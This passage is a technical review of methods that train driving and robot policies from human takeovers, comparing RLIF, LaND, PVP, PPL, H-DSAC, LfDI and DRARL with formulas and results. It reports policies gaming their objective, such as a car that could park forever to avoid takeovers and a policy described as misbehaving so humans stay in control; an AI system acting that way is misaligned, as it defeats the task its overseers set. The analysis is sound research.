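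V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε is how often the learned policy's action differs from the human's or from the reference policy's, whichever is larger. The result requires that β exceeds one half, that the human's own policy would not provoke takeovers, and that training has found a policy with the best possible takeover reward.

The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only V* − V_exp. Suppose the best policy scores 100, the human's own driving scores 40, and the policy behind the human's judgement scores 90. The first part of the bound is then 60 for DAgger and 10 for RLIF. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the bounds cover only the worst case, and either method may do better.

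The last term is large enough to allow the parked car. Suppose the trip from here is worth V_trip, all of it earned on arrival. Waiting one step before driving off reduces that to 0.99 V_trip. If δ is at least the 0.01 V_trip lost, the human has no reason to take over. The same is true at the next step, because the car hasn't moved, so it can stay there for ever. With δ = 0.01 V_trip and ε = 1, the last term equals V_trip, so the theorem allows the trip's entire value to be lost.

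In the simulations, the supervisor used a relative threshold and stepped in when the value of the policy's action was less than 97% of the value of the expert's. Waiting for a step keeps 99% of the value, which is above this threshold, so the supervisor would take over from a parked car only by chance, and no more often than from a good driver.

### Walkers, hoppers and a robot arm

None of RLIF's experiments involved a car. The simulated tasks were rotating a pen in a robot hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The supervisors were programs of varying skill, and the training data started with 10 to 50 recordings of an expert. The table shows success rates in per cent for the pen task and, for the other two, scores scaled so that the reference expert gets 100. It includes only the strongest and weakest supervisors.

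| Task | Supervisor's own level | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walking | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

RLIF learned to hop at 108% of the reference level from a supervisor that hopped at 15%. Its advantage over HG-DAgger was largest with weak supervisors, as one would expect, because HG-DAgger copies the supervisor's corrections and RLIF doesn't.

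The weak supervisors acted badly, however, they timed their takeovers very well because they judged the learner's actions with a value function from a much better policy. When Luo and colleagues replaced this value function with worse ones, the walking score under the weakest supervisor fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34. The training data did not include the true reward, but the timing of the takeovers gave the learner information about it. The initial recordings probably helped too, since copying them alone gave 54 on the pen, 44 on walking and 65 on hopping.

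When takeovers come at random, the penalty doesn't indicate which of the policy's actions were bad. RLIF then did much worse with weak supervisors, and its results varied widely between runs. With strong supervisors, its policies still walked and hopped well, probably because the supervisor's steps always have a reward of 0, while the policy's steps sometimes have −1. This difference pushes the policy towards the supervisor's actions even when takeovers are random. The walking scores fit this explanation, since they stayed close to the supervisor's level.

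In tests on a real robot arm, a person watched and took over with a 3D mouse. The arm used camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, it reached 100% success after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets. In a second task, unfolding a cloth by hooking and pulling it, the arm reached 95% after seven rounds. Each rate was measured over 20 trials. Episodes lasted at most five seconds, and the operator stepped in whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly, so an arm that did nothing would very likely have triggered a takeover.

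Luo and colleagues name the safety of learning by trial during deployment as an open problem, even with a safety driver on board.

### Which takeover-free policy does RLIF choose?

If many policies avoid takeovers completely, the penalty ranks them equally, and soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions decides between them in RLIF. Pronovost and colleagues prove that as the bonus becomes very small, RLIF amounts to choosing the most varied behaviour among the policies that never provoke a takeover. If the supervisor only prevents crashes, a car trained this way might wander around an empty car park instead of standing still, though neither would get it anywhere useful.

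In Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, the lander that never landed was trained with RLIF. On a simulated running task, the RLIF learner bounced up and down and crept forward, even though the supervisor judged every action by its value. With the same kind of supervisor on the landing task, RLIF succeeded in 62% of attempts. Pronovost and colleagues' version, which also keeps the learner close to an earlier policy, succeeded in 99%.

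That version depends on what the earlier policy contributes. Pronovost and colleagues tried one that had learned only from takeovers and landed successfully almost half the time. Further training barely changed its success rate, because the earlier policy contained no information beyond the takeovers. They also prove that whenever several takeover-free policies remain, any tie-breaking rule will pick the wrong one for some task.

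Given a useful earlier policy, a learner that tries to avoid takeovers can become cautious and still act. In one test with a lander, the supervisor objected even to some descents that a good pilot would make. The lander learned to approach more slowly than in any demonstration and to circle back for a second attempt if the first failed.

Pronovost and colleagues also tried ending the episode at each takeover, as Wayve did. Even with the penalty set to zero, the policy learned to avoid takeovers, and its success rate collapsed. Ending the episode cut off all later reward, and this loss outweighed the incentive to stay close to the earlier policy. They recommend that the critic still include the value of the state after a takeover.

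### People also take over when progress stalls

A passenger who wants to get somewhere will not sit in a parked car for long. If people take over because the policy is making no progress, parking incurs a penalty and the argument against RLIF is much weaker.

The best evidence comes from the eight-person study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Over its 24 training runs (about 200,000 steps), progress was lower before a takeover than elsewhere for every participant and every task. The study measured progress as the change in value over several steps, which can detect when a car is parked. RLIF's comparison of single actions may miss this, because each step of waiting loses only 1%, but the lack of progress becomes obvious over ten or twenty steps.

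On takeovers held out for testing, a model based on progress identified 61% of the moments when people were in control, compared with 45% for a model based on single bad actions. Its positive predictions were also correct more often, 17.5% of the time compared with 11.4%, but both rates are low, so much of what makes people step in remains unexplained.

The fitted model also supports the reply less strongly than the word "stall" suggests. In the model, takeovers become more likely when the value falls by 0.158 over nine steps. A motionless robot's value stays the same, so takeovers are less likely, but their probability is still 0.377 per step, and one would soon end any attempt at parking.

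The finding may also partly reflect the instructions, which told participants to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. There is little else to object to when a robot arm has to lift a can, but a safety driver may step in only to prevent crashes.

The same study supports RLIF's other premise, that corrections are an unreliable guide to good actions. A value function trained on the task assigned the human's action a higher value than the robot's own in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Teegavarapu and colleagues also estimated that the average correction made the remaining task time 3.16 times as long as the best action would have, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal than it had been at the start.

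Yet RLIF did poorly when four people supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks, lifting a block and moving a can. It failed to learn either task within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. A method that also had a task reward failed too, so the limit may have been too low. Still, RLIF's success with one operator on two real tasks evidently does not extend to every operator and task.

### A sidewalk robot that predicts its takeovers

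Three years before RLIF, *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) trained a robot on takeovers without a task reward. The four-wheeled robot drove along residential pavements while a person with a remote control followed it. If the robot hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, the person took over, steered it back onto the pavement and let it continue.

LaND, short for learning to navigate from disengagements, trains a network to predict how likely the person is to be in control at each step of a planned sequence of headings, given the current camera image. It has no policy network. The training data record who was in control at each step, so the prediction network can be trained with ordinary supervised learning. Takeovers are rare, so LaND builds each training batch so that half the examples end in one.

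To drive, the robot compares thousands of heading sequences and picks the one with the lowest cost:

Σ [d_h + α‖a_h − g‖²]

Here d_h is the predicted probability that the person is in control at step h, a_h is the planned heading, and g is the direction of the route, such as "left at the junction". The robot follows the first planned heading, then plans again. The test routes had no junctions, so Kahn and colleagues set α to zero, and the robot minimised only predicted takeovers.

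The training examples treat a takeover as permanent, so early takeovers are penalized more than late ones. In a ten-step plan, a takeover that is certain to happen at step three adds 1 to the penalty for each step from three to ten, or 8 in total, while one at step nine adds only 2. This has much the same effect as RLIF's discounting, but only within the length of the plan.

The dataset covered 17.4 kilometres and six hours of driving, with 1,926 takeovers, or about one every nine metres. Kahn and colleagues then tested three methods, all trained on these data, on 2.3 kilometres of pavement that the robot had not seen before:

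| Method | Average distance before a takeover |
|---|---|
| LaND | 87.5 m |
| Behavioural cloning, without the last 2 m before each takeover | 13.4 m |
| Wayve's learning method, with a reward of −1 per takeover | 2.0 m |

A third of LaND's runs were longer than 50 metres, and one exceeded 400. No run with the other methods reached 50. In a separate test, the team ran the robot along 1.3 kilometres of new pavement, retrained it with the recordings added to its training data, and ran it along the same stretch again. The average distance between takeovers rose from 101 to 218 metres, or from roughly 13 takeovers to six.

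The 2.0-metre result is a reason for caution about the reward of −1 and 0, which RLIF later used. With the same reward information, one method drove more than 40 times as far as another. The comparison puts Wayve's method at a disadvantage, though, because that method normally gathers its own data while learning, and Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild it without the original code. RLIF's algorithm is much better suited to old recordings.

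Kahn and colleagues assume that a robot which avoids takeovers will perform the desired task. This is more plausible for their robot than for a car, because the network controls only the heading and the robot cannot avoid takeovers by stopping. The robot could in principle drive back the way it came, since that was not one of the three reasons for a takeover. A car that also controls its speed would need the route term in the cost, but that term only compares headings, so a parked car pointing the right way would satisfy it.

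Recent robotics work still uses takeover prediction. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) trains a network to predict takeovers for a robot arm with a dexterous hand. In that system, however, the learned part only makes small adjustments to a policy that was cloned from demonstrations and already attempts the task.

### Putting the task reward back

Many current methods combine takeovers with a reward for completing the task. This makes driving better than parking only if the takeover penalty is small enough. Suppose a car earns 1 point for arriving in 100 steps and expects one takeover after 50. At γ = 0.99, the arrival is worth 0.37 now. With a penalty of 1, the takeover subtracts 0.61, so the total is −0.24 and parking is still better. With a penalty of 0.5, the total is about +0.06 and the car should drive.

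*Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, limits the penalty for this reason. It penalises several steps before a takeover, the last one most heavily. It does this only for the first few takeovers in an episode, so that the penalties do not dominate the task reward. It also penalises episodes that end in failure, so that doing nothing is penalised too.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate scheduler to decide when an automated helper should take over from the policy. Each call for help lowers the scheduler's score but leaves the policy's task reward unchanged, so the policy has no direct incentive to avoid help by doing nothing.

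Teegavarapu and colleagues go further and add a bonus to the task reward for the human's steps. Their method, Q-OIL, treats corrections as suggestions worth exploring. With a single critic, the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that caused the takeover and raise their estimated value, much as HACO's proxy value did at the edge of the road. Q-OIL therefore uses two critics. One learns only from the task reward. The other adds the bonus to the current step but takes the next state's value from the first critic, so the bonus cannot spread to earlier steps. In simulation, success stayed stable when the researchers varied the bonus from 0.01 to 0.5, whereas with a single critic it fell as the bonus grew.

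## Treating a takeover as a preference: proxy values, predicted futures and a real vehicle

During a takeover, HACO compares the driver's action, such as braking hard behind the van, with the action the policy proposed, such as braking gently. It also penalises the policy for causing the takeover. Three later methods keep the comparison but drop the penalty.

That could bring back two earlier failures seen with HACO, whose car drove to the edge of the road when takeovers carried no penalty and stayed at its starting point when they all carried the same one. A method without a penalty needs another way to keep the policy away from places where the driver steps in, and a way to make the car set off.

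### Opposite values for two actions

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe a method that they first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) gives the human's action a value of +1 and the policy's rejected action a value of −1. On every step under human control, the critic's loss includes

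(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

If hard braking currently scores 0.4 and gentle braking 0.2, the loss is 0.36 + 1.44 = 1.8, and most of it comes from gentle braking scoring far too high.

The expression expands to twice HACO's bracket, Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h), plus the squares of both values and a constant. HACO's bracket alone can push the two values apart without limit, but the squares keep them near +1 and −1. In the CARLA simulator, PVP succeeded in 73% of drives with the squares and 27% without them.

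Most steps have no takeover and therefore no label. PVP handles them with a second loss, which covers all driving:

(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))²

As in HACO, the formula contains no reward and only passes existing values backwards. Without this second loss, the success rate in MetaDrive fell from 86% to 22%.

### What replaces the penalty?

Suppose the driver takes over when the gap to the van has shrunk to 12 metres. As long as the policy would still brake gently at 12 metres, the value of −1 spreads back to the late braking that brought the car there. Once the policy has learned to brake hard at 12 metres, that state is worth +1, and this value spreads back to the late braking instead. The loss then no longer discourages the policy from letting the gap shrink.

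In principle, PVP's values could also attract the policy to places where the human once made a correction, as HACO's probably did.

Peng and colleagues saw takeover-seeking in a simpler design. In a preliminary experiment, they gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control. They could not give −1 to the policy's rejected action because the car never carried it out, so the next state was unknown. The policy learned nothing useful. They report that it behaved badly on purpose so that the human would always be in control, but they give no figures, and reward maximisation alone could explain the behaviour.

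PVP is less exposed to this problem. It assigns +1 to hard braking, whoever does it, so the policy can obtain the high value by braking hard. But Peng and colleagues did not test separately whether PVP's policy still drifts towards places with many corrections. The way people supervised probably helped prevent such drift. They were advised to drive the first one or two episodes themselves and then take over whenever the car did something they would not have done, so high values lay all along the route, not only near hazards.

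The same instructions also discourage the car from standing still. A person who wants to reach the destination will take over from a stationary car and accelerate, which gives accelerating a value of +1 and waiting a value of −1. The car still sometimes failed to pull away at the start of a drive, even after the human had shown it how several times. Pulling away takes only a moment, so the recordings contained few examples of it. Peng and colleagues fixed this by drawing half of every training batch from the human's steps, much as intervention-weighted regression does.

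### Fewer takeovers without fewer crashes

In MetaDrive, people trained PVP and HACO with three different input devices, for 40,000 steps each:

| Device | Method | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | HACO | 53% | 42 | 1.45 | 36% |
| Steering wheel | PVP | 26% | 12 | 1.54 | 81% |
| Gamepad | HACO | 71% | 55 | 1.97 | 0% |
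| Gamepad | PVP | 19% | 21 | 1.31 | 92% |
| Keyboard | HACO | 48% | 130 | 1.65 | 14% |
| Keyboard | PVP | 37% | 77 | 0.90 | 86% |

With the steering wheel, PVP halved the human's share of the driving, but its policy crashed slightly more often per test drive than HACO's. The comparison is a little unfair because PVP's car usually got further and so had more opportunities to hit something. But among PVP's own three policies, the keyboard one needed the most human driving and had the fewest test crashes. Most of these figures come from single runs, so the order could change, but they don't support using the takeover rate as a measure of safety.

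PVP's best crash rate, 0.90 per drive, is also more than twice the human's 0.39. A policy trained for a million steps with a reward and a collision penalty crashed 0.47 times per drive, although it completed only 70% of its drives. PVP learned to reach the destination much better than it learned to avoid collisions.

A later experiment tested more directly whether a robot would stand still when it should move. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, added a term for copying the human's actions to the training objective and trained a wheeled delivery robot in a corridor. Training took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision. A test run failed if the robot hit something or got stuck where it should have kept moving. In one test, a person suddenly stepped in front of the robot and left after two seconds, and the robot had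 to stop and set off again. It succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with 60% for a cloned policy. The robot also passed 85% of static obstacles and 90% of walking people. These rates don't separate collisions from getting stuck, but a robot that never moved would have failed every test.

### One takeover, several predicted states

PVP compares two actions only in states where the human is already in control. If the driver steps in early, the car never reaches the more dangerous states, and the policy gets no examples of what to do there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predictions to fill this gap.

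Once a second, their software predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if it repeats the policy's current action, and draws this path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash or off the road, the human takes over for the next second. At every step of the takeover, the software predicts a new path from the action the policy would have taken. It then records the human's action as better than the policy's, both in the current state and in the first L predicted states.

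Suppose the driver takes over 15 metres behind the van, and the policy's gentle braking would let the gap shrink by about half a metre per step. With L = 4, a single step of the takeover trains the policy to prefer hard braking at 15, 14.5, 14, 13.5 and 13 metres, although the car only reached 15.

The loss for Predictive Preference Learning (PPL) has two parts:

−log σ(β log π(a_h|s̃) − β log π(a_n|s̃)) − log π(a_h|s)

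The first part covers the comparisons. In it, s̃ is the current state or a predicted one, and σ turns any number into a probability. This part falls as the human's action becomes more likely relative to the policy's rejected one. With β = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, it falls slowly, from 0.69 when both actions are equally likely to 0.49 when the human's is a hundred times as likely. The second part trains the policy to copy the human's action in the states that actually occurred.

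PPL succeeded in 81% of test drives with both the comparison and the copying term, 42% with copying alone, and 4% with the comparison alone. In the last case, the trained program standing in for the human was in control for 58% of the steps. The comparison alone probably failed because it depends only on a ratio, so a policy can satisfy it by making gentle braking very unlikely and then doing something else, such as swerving.

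PPL has no value function, so credit for a correction cannot spread to the actions that led to it. Training therefore doesn't reinforce actions for provoking a later takeover, which removes the mechanism behind takeover-seeking in HACO and EGPO. But the loss doesn't discourage actions that lead to danger either. The predictions run forward from the takeover, so braking too late before it gets no label. PPL instead relies on the driver seeing the forecast and stepping in up to a second earlier.

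### How far ahead to predict

If L is too short, the comparisons cover few of the dangerous states, and PPL has little advantage over copying. If L is too long, the human's action may no longer suit the predicted state. Suppose a driver steers gently to the left to pass a traffic cone. Four steps further on, gentle steering might still clear the cone. After ten steps, it might clip the cone, so the driver would steer harder or brake, but the software would still record gentle steering as the better choice.

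Cai and colleagues express this compromise as a limit on how much worse the policy can perform than the human:

J(human) − J(policy) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

J is the expected total reward for the task, which the learner never sees, and ε is the error left after training. δ_pref measures how much the recorded comparisons differ from those the human and the policy would produce in the predicted states. δ_dist measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from the states the policy visits when driving alone. The paper argues that a longer horizon increases δ_pref and reduces δ_dist.

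The argument about δ_dist is most convincing early in training, when the policy would still drive into the predicted states. Once the policy has learned to avoid them, adding more of them could make the data less like its actual driving. The formula also doesn't determine L. In MetaDrive, success was highest at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds, and fell beyond that. With L from 3 to 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. The team used L = 6 for fitting a ring over a peg with a robot arm.

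These predictions came from running the simulator forward, which a real car can't do. Cai and colleagues also tried a simple model of the car's own motion that treats all other road users as stationary, and the success rate fell only slightly, from 81% to 78%. On a real road, this assumption could cause false alarms. A car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in a second, so the model would predict a crash within a second with any van less than 14 metres ahead, even one pulling away.

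### Results with people and with a program

Cai and colleagues tested PPL with five students as supervisors and again with a trained program in their place. PPL had 10,000 training steps with the students, the same as the other methods in the table, but only 6,000 with the program.

| Method | Human control | Success after human training | Program control | Success after program training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
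| PPL | 29% | 76% | 20% | 80% |
| PVP | 49% | 46% | 25% | 56% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 32% | 45% | 29% | 49% |
| HACO | 63% | 11% | 26% | 36% |
| The supervisor itself | – | 95% | – | 83% |

The program followed the same takeover rule for every method, so PPL's advantage there must come from how it uses the corrections, not from better-timed takeovers. With human supervisors, training took 12 minutes.

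The takeover rate and the number of crashes both fell during training with people, but because a human was still stepping in, the drop in crashes doesn't show how safely the policy drives alone. For the tests without a supervisor, Cai and colleagues report success and the share of the route completed, but no collision or departure rates. Success is a poor substitute for those rates in this benchmark, because a car can hit something and still arrive. PVP's gamepad policy completed 92% of its drives but averaged 1.31 crashes per drive.

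The program also took over when the car's average speed was too low, so a stationary car would have produced comparisons in favour of accelerating. PPL's route completion was 92%, so its policy cannot mostly stand still. Cai and colleagues did not test PPL without the speed rule, so their results do not show whether it can avoid standing still when the supervisor only prevents crashes.

### A critic that also estimates uncertainty

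Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, took PVP's labels out of the simulator and onto a real vehicle. Theirs is a different group from the one behind HACO. Their method, Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (H-DSAC), replaces PVP's single value for each action with a bell curve that has a mean Q and a standard deviation σ. For a human action, the loss is

(1 − Q)² / (2σ²) + η log σ

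For the policy's rejected action, −1 replaces 1. If hard braking has a mean of 0.5, the pull towards 1 has a strength of 0.5 when σ is 1 and of 2 when σ is 0.5. An error therefore counts more where the critic's estimate is precise. The second term, weighted by η, keeps the critic from reducing its loss by making σ large. As in PVP, the critic then passes these values back to steps without a takeover, but as whole distributions and with a bonus for varied actions.

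The varied actions are a surprising choice. When Peng and colleagues built PVP on soft actor-critic, which also varies its actions, the car swerved unpredictably, supervisors struggled to react, and success in CARLA fell from 73% to 20%. H-DSAC did not have this problem in MetaDrive:

| Method | Training steps | Steps under human control | Crashes in training | Crashes per test drive | Test success |
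|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | – | 0.39 | 97% |
| Behavioural cloning | – | 50,000 | – | 0.12 | 0% |
| Same type of critic, trained on a reward | 1,000,000 | none | 7,440 | 0.47 | 77% |
| PVP | 50,000 | 15,700 | 34 | 0.65 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.31 | 83% |

H-DSAC and PVP needed almost the same amount of human driving, and their success rates differed by less than the variation between runs. The clear difference is that H-DSAC had half as many crashes in testing as PVP, which a comparison of takeovers would not have shown.

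Crashes per drive can also mislead, because a car that stops or leaves the road early has less time to hit anything. The cloned policy had the fewest crashes per drive but never reached its destination. H-DSAC had fewer than the human, but it failed to finish 17% of its drives.

### Almost three hours on campus roads

For the real trial, Li and colleagues trained an unmanned ground vehicle on a route through the Tianjin University campus, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. Separate software combined the sensor readings into 240 distances to nearby obstacles, which the policy received instead of camera images. The policy also received the vehicle's speed, its position and heading in the lane, the next 30 points of the route and instructions such as "turn left". These inputs made the learning problem much easier than Wayve's, where the policy had to find the road in an image, but the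 traffic made the task harder.

A driver could take over at any time with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training ran for 100,000 steps at ten per second, which comes to 2 hours and 47 minutes, though Li and colleagues report about two hours. The vehicle drove continuously rather than in separate episodes.

For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle drove almost randomly and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. The takeover rate jumped around 50,000 steps, when the team introduced more complicated traffic, and fell again by 60,000. From about 80,000 steps, it could complete the route without help.

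In testing, the vehicle completed the training route, stopping for a crossing pedestrian and steering around another during a left turn. On a route it had not trained on, it passed an obstacle and a stationary vehicle and got through a busy junction. Li and colleagues plot the takeover rate but do not report the total number of takeovers, the number of test runs, or any count of collisions, near-collisions or lane departures. The trial shows that a policy can learn a campus route in traffic within an afternoon. It provides almost no evidence about how safely the policy drives, since the takeover rate would also fall if the driver came to trust the vehicle more.

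The vehicle completed the route without a takeover, so it did not simply stand still, and its policy probably did not seek takeovers. But the trial did not test what prevented either failure. The driver had a route to finish and was presumably unwilling to sit in a stationary vehicle.

The same group also measured how much a policy trained on takeovers still had to learn. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same MetaDrive results for the same type of learner, although it gives PVP 0.90 crashes per test drive instead of 0.65. The group then copied the policy and trained the copy for another 950,000 steps without a human, rewarding progress, speed and arrival and penalizing collisions. At each step, the car used the copy's action only if a critic predicted, with more than 85% confidence, that it would earn more reward than the original's.

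Test crashes fell from 0.31 to 0.16 per drive, and success rose from 83% to 91%. The explicit collision penalty therefore removed about half of the crashes that remained after training on takeovers. The policy trained only on takeovers crashed in one scene where the combined system did not, and in another it waited behind slow traffic that the combined system overtook. The extra training with the penalty caused about 140 crashes, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

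## Late and unnecessary takeovers

A driver who comes to trust the policy, as the one on the Tianjin campus may have, waits longer before taking over, and the delay changes what the policy learns from each takeover. Drivers also take over when the policy has done nothing wrong, for example because they want to go faster or dislike how the car takes a bend. Most training methods still treat a takeover as evidence that the policy made a mistake shortly before it.

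### What bad timing costs

The same person often chooses different moments to step in when shown the same failure again. For *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene. More than half of the marks differed by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Nothing was at stake for these operators, so drivers in traffic may be more consistent.

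Pronovost and colleagues tested the effect of delay on a simulated lander by making the supervisor take over a fixed number of steps late. RLIF, which penalises only the last step before a takeover, landed successfully 62% of the time with no delay, 35% with a 20-step delay and 1% with a 32-step delay. Their own version, which keeps the learner close to an earlier policy, stayed at about 99% even with a 64-step delay.

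They also tested missed and unnecessary takeovers. Their version still landed 95% of the time after training with a supervisor that missed 99% of the moments when it should have stepped in. Unnecessary takeovers did more harm. Success fell to 61% when they interrupted 99% of otherwise acceptable flights. A missed takeover only weakens the penalty for a mistake, while an unnecessary one ends the flight before the rest can be observed. But training lasted 2.5 million steps, so the supervisor had many chances to catch each mistake. A safety driver has few chances, and any missed takeover could result in a crash.

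Delay also hurts a learner that copies corrections. Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid with equal amounts of expert data at three levels of delay. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium and 3,343 with long. Runs failed about three times as often with long delays as with short ones.

### A threshold that rises with trust

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), assumes that the driver keeps a running total of the policy's errors. Let c*(s, a) be the error the driver sees in one action. The driver takes over at step t if

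Σ c*(s_i, a_i) > α, summed over the steps from t − w to t

where w is the length of the driver's memory, for example 30 steps, and α is the driver's threshold. One serious error can exceed α immediately, while small errors have to add up. An attentive driver has a low threshold. Distraction raises it, and so does trust, because a driver who has seen the policy recover from small mistakes expects it to do so again.

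Suppose the policy drifts towards the kerb and each step adds an error of 0.1. A driver with α = 1 takes over after about ten steps, and one with α = 2.5 after about 25. A driver with α = 3.5 never takes over, because the errors from the last 30 steps never add up to more than about 3.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found stalls in progress towards the goal before takeovers. This also suggests that people judge a whole stretch of behaviour, though the study did not measure a sum of errors.

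The car can't record α, so LfDI asks the driver for it, either after each takeover or once all the driving is over. The driver chooses one of four levels:

| Level | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The policy has made a minor mistake, such as slowing slightly |
| 2 | The car will crash within ten steps if nobody acts, has slowed a lot, or has missed a clear opportunity to proceed |
| 3 | Only immediate action can prevent failure |
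| 4 | The car has crashed, or the driver can no longer prevent failure |

Zhu and colleagues raised the target level as the policy improved, to imitate growing trust. Their drivers sometimes took over late without being told to, because some did not react in time and others waited to see whether the car would recover.

### Which stretches of driving can be compared?

EIL's fixed window works poorly for late takeovers because a short window misses the original mistake and a long one also includes acceptable driving. When Zhu and colleagues labelled all 30 steps before each takeover as bad, EIL performed poorly.

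LfDI instead compares whole segments of w steps and learns which has the higher total cost. It ranks a segment that ended in a takeover above one that did not, provided that the first segment's level is at least as high as the second's. Here are four segments, with what their levels imply about the total error:

| Segment | Takeover at the end? | Level | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 3 | above 3 |
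| B | yes | 1 | above 1 |
| C | no | 1 | at most 1 |
| D | no | 2 | at most 2 |

LfDI can rank A above C and D, and B above C. It cannot compare B with D, because B's total might be 1.5 and D's 1.8. It cannot compare A with B, because a sudden serious error could have given B a total of 5. It also cannot compare C with D, because both totals could be close to zero.

EIL would count D as good enough because nobody took over. LfDI gives more weight to an attentive driver's inaction, since it can rank C below every segment that ended in a takeover. LfDI also makes good use of very late takeovers. It ranks a level 4 takeover above every segment without a takeover, so a level 4 takeover is strong evidence that something went wrong, although it gives little information about when.

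### From comparisons to a policy

A neural network learns a cost c(s, a) for each action. If C_i and C_j are the total costs of two segments, the predicted probability that segment i is worse is

P(i worse than j) = e^(C_i) / (e^(C_i) + e^(C_j))

If A currently costs 3 and C costs 1, the probability is 88%, and training pushes it higher. Suppose A consists of 20 steps of ordinary following and 10 of braking too gently. Ordinary following also appears in segments without a takeover, so raising its cost does little to separate the two groups, while raising the cost of the gentle braking separates them well. The network can therefore assign a high cost to part of a long window without anyone marking where the mistake began.

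The comparisons determine only differences in cost. Adding the same amount to every step would leave all the probabilities unchanged. LfDI therefore has a second loss, which takes the driver's action a*, adds random noise ε, and trains the network to make the cost equal to the size of the noise:

(c(s, a* + ε) − ‖ε‖)²

The driver's own action should then cost about nothing. Without this loss, the policy failed in 99% of test drives on a simulated motorway.

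Finally, leaving aside a term that keeps the network's weights small, the policy minimises

c(s, π(s))² + ‖π(s) − a*‖²

The first term applies to all states, so it pushes the policy to brake harder behind the van before the point where the driver stepped in, even though the recording has no human action to copy there. The second term is HG-DAgger's loss and applies only to states where the driver was in control.

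### Fewer failures on a simulated motorway

Human drivers supervised the policy in highway-env, a simple simulator that shows traffic from above. Zhu and colleagues collected roughly 2,200 takeovers for driving along a four-lane motorway, 800 for crossing a roundabout and 1,000 for turning left across traffic. A drive counted as a failure if the car hit another vehicle, left the road or drove on the wrong side, so the failure rates below include more than crashes.

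| Method | Motorway distance | Motorway failures | Roundabout completed | Roundabout failures | Left turn completed | Left-turn failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61% | 36% | 52% | 45% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61% | 30% | 48% | 44% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72% | 24% | 51% | 40% |

EIL drove fastest on the motorway and failed every time. Zhu and colleagues explain that it rewards any driving the safety driver has not interrupted, including dangerous driving before a late takeover. LfDI was about 5% slower than HG-DAgger but travelled 82% further, so it did not avoid failures just by driving slowly. On the left turn, LfDI's advantage was no larger than the variation in the results. Other cars in the simulator often crashed there and blocked the junction, and even an expert could not always get past them.

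Some of LfDI's advantage came from crashes rather than takeovers. It also trained on drives that nobody supervised, and the software automatically assigned level 4 to any that failed. Without those drives, its motorway failure rate rose from 34% to 50%. That is still much lower than HG-DAgger's 85%, but a company can't let real cars crash to get the rest of the improvement.

The method also depends on drivers reporting accurately how late they were. When Zhu and colleagues used the target level instead of the driver's own answer, the failure rate rose to 58%. Professional safety drivers may be reluctant to admit to a level 3 or 4.

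### Takeovers that are not the policy's fault

LfDI assumes that every takeover responds to an error by the policy. *DRARL* (disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning; Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first tries to determine whether the policy made an error. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues studied 2,843 disengagements of automated cars in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilt representative cases in the CARLA simulator. Some takeovers are casual, with no problem to correct. Others respond to a fault elsewhere in the car, such as perception software missing rubbish on the road.

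DRARL checks whether the behaviour of other road users can explain a takeover. Suppose a cyclist approaches a junction. A model trained on the policy's past drives generates 1,000 positions that the cyclist might reach in one second, and the software fits a probability distribution to them. If the cyclist's actual position has a probability below 0.01%, the software treats the state as out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike anything in those past drives.

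The software repeats this check for every road user in the recording. The reason starts at the first out-of-distribution state and ends at the takeover. If the software finds no such state, it classifies the takeover as casual and discards it.

Zhou and colleagues assumed that 2,400 single frames of normal driving were casual takeovers. The check correctly found no reason for a takeover in 92.5% of them, or 99.7% when it counted only road users within 20 metres. It was also right in 94.7% of 600 cases with rubbish on the road. The results on normal driving show that the check rarely raises a false alarm in ordinary traffic, but not how often it misses a real mistake by the policy.

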